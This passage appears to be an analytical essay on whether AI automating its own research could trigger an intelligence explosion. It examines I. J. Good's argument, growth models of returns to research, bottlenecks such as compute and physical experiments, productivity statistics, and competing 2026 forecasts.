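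The five technologies don't form a trend of their own. Battery prices fell more slowly than computing had half a century earlier.

### Why adoption can speed up while productivity slows

Since about 1970, inventions have spread faster and the price of the newest one has fallen at a record pace, but productivity has grown more slowly and the yield of each researcher has declined. Breakthrough patents rose again after 1985, and none of these results contradicts the others.

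Faster diffusion raises growth only while the backlog of earlier inventions clears. After that, growth depends on how often inventions come and how much each one adds. Suppose that one important invention appears every ten years and eventually raises output by 20%. If each takes fifty years to spread, five are spreading at any time, and each adds 0.4% a year, for a total of 2%. If each takes only ten years, one is spreading at a time and adds the same 2% a year. If the next inventions raise output by only 10% each, growth falls to 1% a year, even though they spread in ten years instead of fifty.

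Gordon thinks this is roughly what happened, because inventions since 1970 have mostly concerned entertainment, communication and information. According to a conference volume from the Cato Institute, industries producing information technology make up only 2.5% of output but accounted for most of the growth in total factor productivity since the 1970s. Even 20% annual productivity growth in those industries would add only about 0.5 percentage points to the growth of the whole economy. Gordon also summarises an argument by the economic historian Gregory Clark, who thinks that service workers from the fourteenth century could, with a little training, do many of today's jobs in cooking, serving and cleaning.

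Counts of users also start long before an invention has its full effect. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, asks why growth sped up only in the 1920s when so many of Gordon's great inventions date from 1870 to 1920. The economic historian Paul David had explained the delay for electricity in 1990. Steam-powered factories ran every machine from one engine through shafts and belts, so owners stacked the machines on several floors around it. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big savings came when they gave each machine its own motor and put up single-storey buildings with the machines arranged in the order of the work. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and more than half by 1919.

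Businesses may now be at a similar stage with AI. Their investment in software grew by 11.1% a year from 2019 to 2024, while total factor productivity growth slowed in 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. This is equally consistent with firms paying for a reorganisation that has not yet raised productivity and with much of the spending being wasted. Office software is quicker to replace than a factory building, so any gains should arrive sooner than they did with electricity. If AI is used in most working hours by the early 2030s and productivity is still growing at about 2% a year, the comparison with electric motors will be hard to defend.

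## Whether AI that does research would differ from earlier waves

Electric motors changed how people worked, but people still had to invent each better motor. If AI takes over the inventing, earlier waves may be a poor guide to what comes next. This gives believers in a singularity an argument that doesn't depend on past acceleration.

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, made the argument in 1965:

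1. Suppose that a machine can far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good called this an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

The last step, which Good thought would "unquestionably" happen, doesn't follow from the others. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better than itself, the second designs one that is 5% better, and the percentage gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on its designer, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

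In the same year Herbert Simon, an American economist and AI pioneer, predicted that computers would be able to do anything a person can do. But he expected only a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity". The economist William Nordhaus thinks in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) that if Simon was right about computers, he was probably wrong about productivity.

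In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill the gap in Good's argument by proposing that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Turing, who helped to design the computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. Also, many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

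### Whether earlier technologies did any inventing

Like AI, printing, steam and computers each made something far cheaper, spread through many trades and helped to improve themselves. Steam engines, for example, pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers use today's computers to design the next chips.

People still had to do the inventing after printing and steam power arrived. Printing let Tycho Brahe compare two sets of astronomical tables, but he had to notice for himself that both were wrong.

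Computers did a little inventing. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. In 2006 NASA flew an antenna whose shape came from a program that tried random variations and kept the best. In both cases people had first put the problem into a form that a program could search, and neither program could help write its successor.

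By the end of 2026, AI had gone much further and was doing some of the inventing, at least in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to certain hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), a specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years said that the proof contains a completely new construction. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper in which its model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

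### When automated research speeds up, and when it fades

In Kremer's loop between people and ideas, technology fed more people, who had more ideas, until birth rates fell. AI could take the place of population growth in this loop. A new human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, but a company can start another copy of a program in seconds.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers if AI reached expert level at today's running costs. Leading developers now employ thousands.

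Whether progress would then accelerate depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software and E for research effort. In a standard growth model,

growth rate of A = cEᵃ / Aᵇ

where c is a constant. The exponent a is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and b measures how quickly further improvements get harder.

1. If people do the research and their number stays the same, A rises while E does not. The growth rate falls, and progress fades.
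2. If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. E then grows in proportion to A.
3. The growth rate of A therefore becomes proportional to Aᵃ⁻ᵇ. In the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, this makes r equal to 1 + a − b.
4. If a is greater than b, growth accelerates and A reaches infinity at a finite date. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If a is smaller, progress fades even though AI does all the work.

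The ratio a/b is the return to research, and progress accelerates only if this ratio is above 1. The table shows how long successive doublings of A take when the first one takes a year and a is 0.6.

| Return to research | 1st doubling | 10th doubling | 20th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 year | 3.5 years | 14 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1.5 | 1 year | 3.4 months | 26 days |

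With a return of 1.5, infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years.

### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad doubts that fast growth could last. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the remaining fish get harder to catch, even for a better angler. Drug companies obtained more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad also cites Bloom and colleagues' finding that sustaining Moore's law took ever more researchers.

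The chip figures are less damaging to Good's argument than they seem. When growth is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year and research effort by about 7%, so the return was about 5. If better chips had automatically supplied proportionally more chip researchers, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting much harder to find. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a return of only about a third, so progress would have slowed under the same assumption.

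AI software seems to fall between the two. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates for the return of 1.2 to 1.9 in three branches of AI research. If the return stayed in that range and there were no other bottlenecks, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates a return of about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. A return of 1 is the borderline between acceleration and fading. But some estimates of the growth in efficiency are as high as tenfold a year, which would give a return of about 2.1. This range is too wide to settle yet whether progress would accelerate or fade.

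Even if the return is clearly above 1 today, it may later fall below 1. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a model in which a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad objects that most of Bostrom's reasons for expecting easy progress concern the first improvements after a breakthrough. That is a fair criticism of a forecast of infinite intelligence, but it is weaker against a forecast of upheaval. With a return of 1.5, as in the last row of the table, the first ten doublings take less than six years and make the software a thousand times as efficient. If the return then fell below 1, there would be no mathematical singularity, but a great deal could already have changed.

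Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. One of his examples is that exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady gain in points means exponential growth in the odds. He is more convincing when he points out that transistor counts on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent.

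Growth models avoid this problem by measuring how much research a system gets done, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the usual models for merging improvements that let a system do the same tasks more efficiently with those that let it do tasks it couldn't do before. Greater efficiency makes it possible to run more copies of a program, but if the program can't plan a good experiment, running more copies doesn't give it that ability.

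### Slow tasks and physical experiments

If AI could do nine-tenths of a project instantly and the last tenth took as long as before, the project would finish ten times as fast. Further improvements in AI would not speed it up further until they helped with the last tenth. Thorstad thinks a single obstacle of this kind could stop an intelligence explosion.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reply that this bottleneck may keep shrinking. If AI does 99% of the work instead of 90%, the project goes a hundred times as fast as it would without AI. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. They conclude that bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if automation advances quickly enough. Whether it will is very uncertain, since according to Chan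 and colleagues nobody has data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate.

Computing power could be one such bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion. Computing power is much less of a constraint if small experiments are informative enough. Researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from small ones, but it is unclear how far this method can replace large experiments.

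Time is another constraint, because training a leading model can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord stresses how long each round of AI improving AI takes, which most other models of this process leave out. If a round always takes at least three months, there can be at most four rounds a year, and AI can't become infinitely capable by a finite date unless a single round brings an infinite improvement. But if each of those four rounds doubled the software's efficiency, the gain would still be 16-fold a year. Developers can also improve a model after its main training, which takes less time than training a new one.

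Adding researchers doesn't help much with work that has to happen in sequence. Epoch AI warns that this could delay a singularity. The usual estimates of the return to research come from years in which lab staff doubled or tripled annually, so they may be a poor guide to what happens when the workforce grows a hundredfold in a few months.

Outside computing, research often depends on slow physical steps, such as growing a new crop for a season or building a factory for a new chip. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology as a whole very much, because of slow experiments, supply chains and regulation. They give the example of AI helping to design both a virus and a vaccine. The virus would spread by itself, but people would have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. A better researcher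 might need fewer experiments, and simulations could replace some of them, but neither would cut a five-year clinical trial to a week.

Mathematics has almost none of these obstacles, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a formal proof. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues suggested that AI might solve long-standing puzzles in mathematics while progress in messier fields stayed slow. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture appeared three weeks later. The proofs show that AI can have important new ideas, but they are weak evidence about how fast AI could advance medicine or manufacturing.

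### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI now writes most of the code at the companies that develop it. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with no more than broad human supervision. By August, that share had risen to 26%.

The second figure is more relevant to Good's argument, because writing code is only part of research. Someone also has to decide what to try and work out why an experiment failed. AI is improving at these tasks too. In April 2026, Anthropic compared its model's choices about how to continue a research project with those of human researchers, and the model's choices were better 64% of the time. But GPT-6 still failed some debugging problems that experienced researchers at OpenAI could solve in hours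 or days.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether this help is already enough for AI progress to accelerate by itself, without more people or chips. They measured ability with Epoch AI's capabilities index:

1. With a return to research of about 1, software efficiency grows by 1% for every 1% increase in research effort.
2. A 1% gain in software efficiency raises a model's score on the index by about 0.065 points.
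3. To keep the loop going, those 0.065 points must in turn raise research effort by at least 1%. Each full point must therefore raise it by about 15%.

They then estimated the actual effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound increase of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

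Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold is too high. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over 16 points is only about 4% a point. But these are averages, which can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last ten points, it would be about 15% a point, which is at the threshold. So AI has probably not been driving its own acceleration for most of this period, but the calculation doesn't rule out that it will soon start to.

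### From more code to more output

Outside the laboratories, much of the extra coding seems not to reach users. In a study that MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

Those two numbers would fit if coding made up a little over a third of the work behind a release and the rest went no faster. In that case, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56%. Some of the extra code may also have little value. Firms may eventually reorganise the rest of the work, as factory owners did for electric motors.

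American productivity has been growing faster than usual. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that it rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). Output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune. But growth in total factor productivity slowed in 2025, so much of that year's gain may have come from more equipment per worker. World output is still growing by about 3% a year.

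Nordhaus explains why rapid progress in computing need not speed up the whole economy. People can't eat electronic output, and production requires labour, energy and materials as well as information. What matters is how easily information can replace the other inputs:

- If it replaces them easily, firms spend a growing share of their budgets on computing as it gets cheaper. The fastest-improving input takes over, and growth can accelerate without limit.
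- If it does not, the slow-improving inputs take a growing share of spending, and further progress in computing eventually hardly matters.

Nordhaus found that American consumers behaved more as in the second case. Between 1929 and 2012, they tended to devote a shrinking share of their spending to the categories whose prices fell fastest. This evidence concerns only what people buy, but in his model unlimited growth requires easy substitution in production, where AI that could replace workers would make a difference.

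He proposed six tests of whether a singularity was approaching, including whether productivity growth and capital's share of income were rising. In the version he published in 2021, Nordhaus concluded that it was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of his tests and adds others. Its results of 1 July 2026 were:

| Evidence for a transformation | Indicators |
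|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Interest rates; electricity generation; information equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; two measures of how much of a product's cost goes to capital |

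The Lab found no decisive evidence of a transformation. The two "strong" results are weaker than the label suggests, because both indicators were already rising before modern AI and the Lab's method counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. The neutral results for growth are not decisive either, since an intelligence explosion could begin inside a few companies before it affected national output.

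### Two forecasts from November 2026

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development a great deal. They give AI a 35% to 65% chance of beating top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

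Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already brought forward one author's median date for the automation of coding, a less demanding milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

An estimate of current research speed is better evidence for a forecast about 2027 than any curve fitted to past centuries. But the estimate comes from one laboratory, and a speed-up so far does not show that the return to research will stay above 1 once people no longer do the work.

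On the same day, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They also call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. In their view, the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They point to a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones.

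The two groups disagree most about whether success at checkable tasks will carry over to other tasks. The year's evidence is consistent with either view. AI has proved famous theorems, while software releases have risen far less than coding activity. The AI Futures Project's forecast will be easier to test than Kapoor and colleagues' view, because its dates are close. Slow change in the wider economy would fit their view, but the economy would also change slowly in the early stages of an explosion confined to a few laboratories.

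### How far each side depends on a view of history

Fisher and Severini see disagreements like this as more about philosophy and history than about technology. They distinguish "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, from "skeptics", and identify three questions that both groups must answer: whether intelligence is possible without biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether innovations will arrive faster than the obstacles to further innovation.

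The third question leads to three possible outcomes. If obstacles multiply faster than innovations, technology stagnates. If they multiply at the same rate, progress is steady. If innovations multiply faster, a singularity follows. Fisher and Severini think people choose among these outcomes largely by how they interpret the past, and that no scientific proof can settle which is right.

This describes the older debate well. Kurzweil saw exponential growth throughout the history of the universe, while Modis saw S-curves nearly everywhere. Modis's assumption has misled him too. He fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet.

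Forecasts that look more scientific can depend on the same beliefs. Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied instead on surveys of experts. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run, so many of them probably already took the idea of superintelligence seriously.

The models of 2025 and 2026 depend less on the distant past, but they still use historical evidence. Good's argument depends on the return to research, which economists estimate from the past growth of technology and research effort. Thorstad's doubts rest on the history of drugs, crops and chips. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor supported their case for slow change by citing the decades that factories took to reorganise around electric motors. Each side assumes that some part of the historical record will still apply when AI does the research,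 but no earlier case exists to test that assumption.

Still, Fisher and Severini probably go too far in saying that the questions have no scientific answers. Whether AI research has a return above 1 is a factual question. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI researchers. With those figures, outsiders could estimate the return much more accurately and see whether it stays as high as AI does more of the work.
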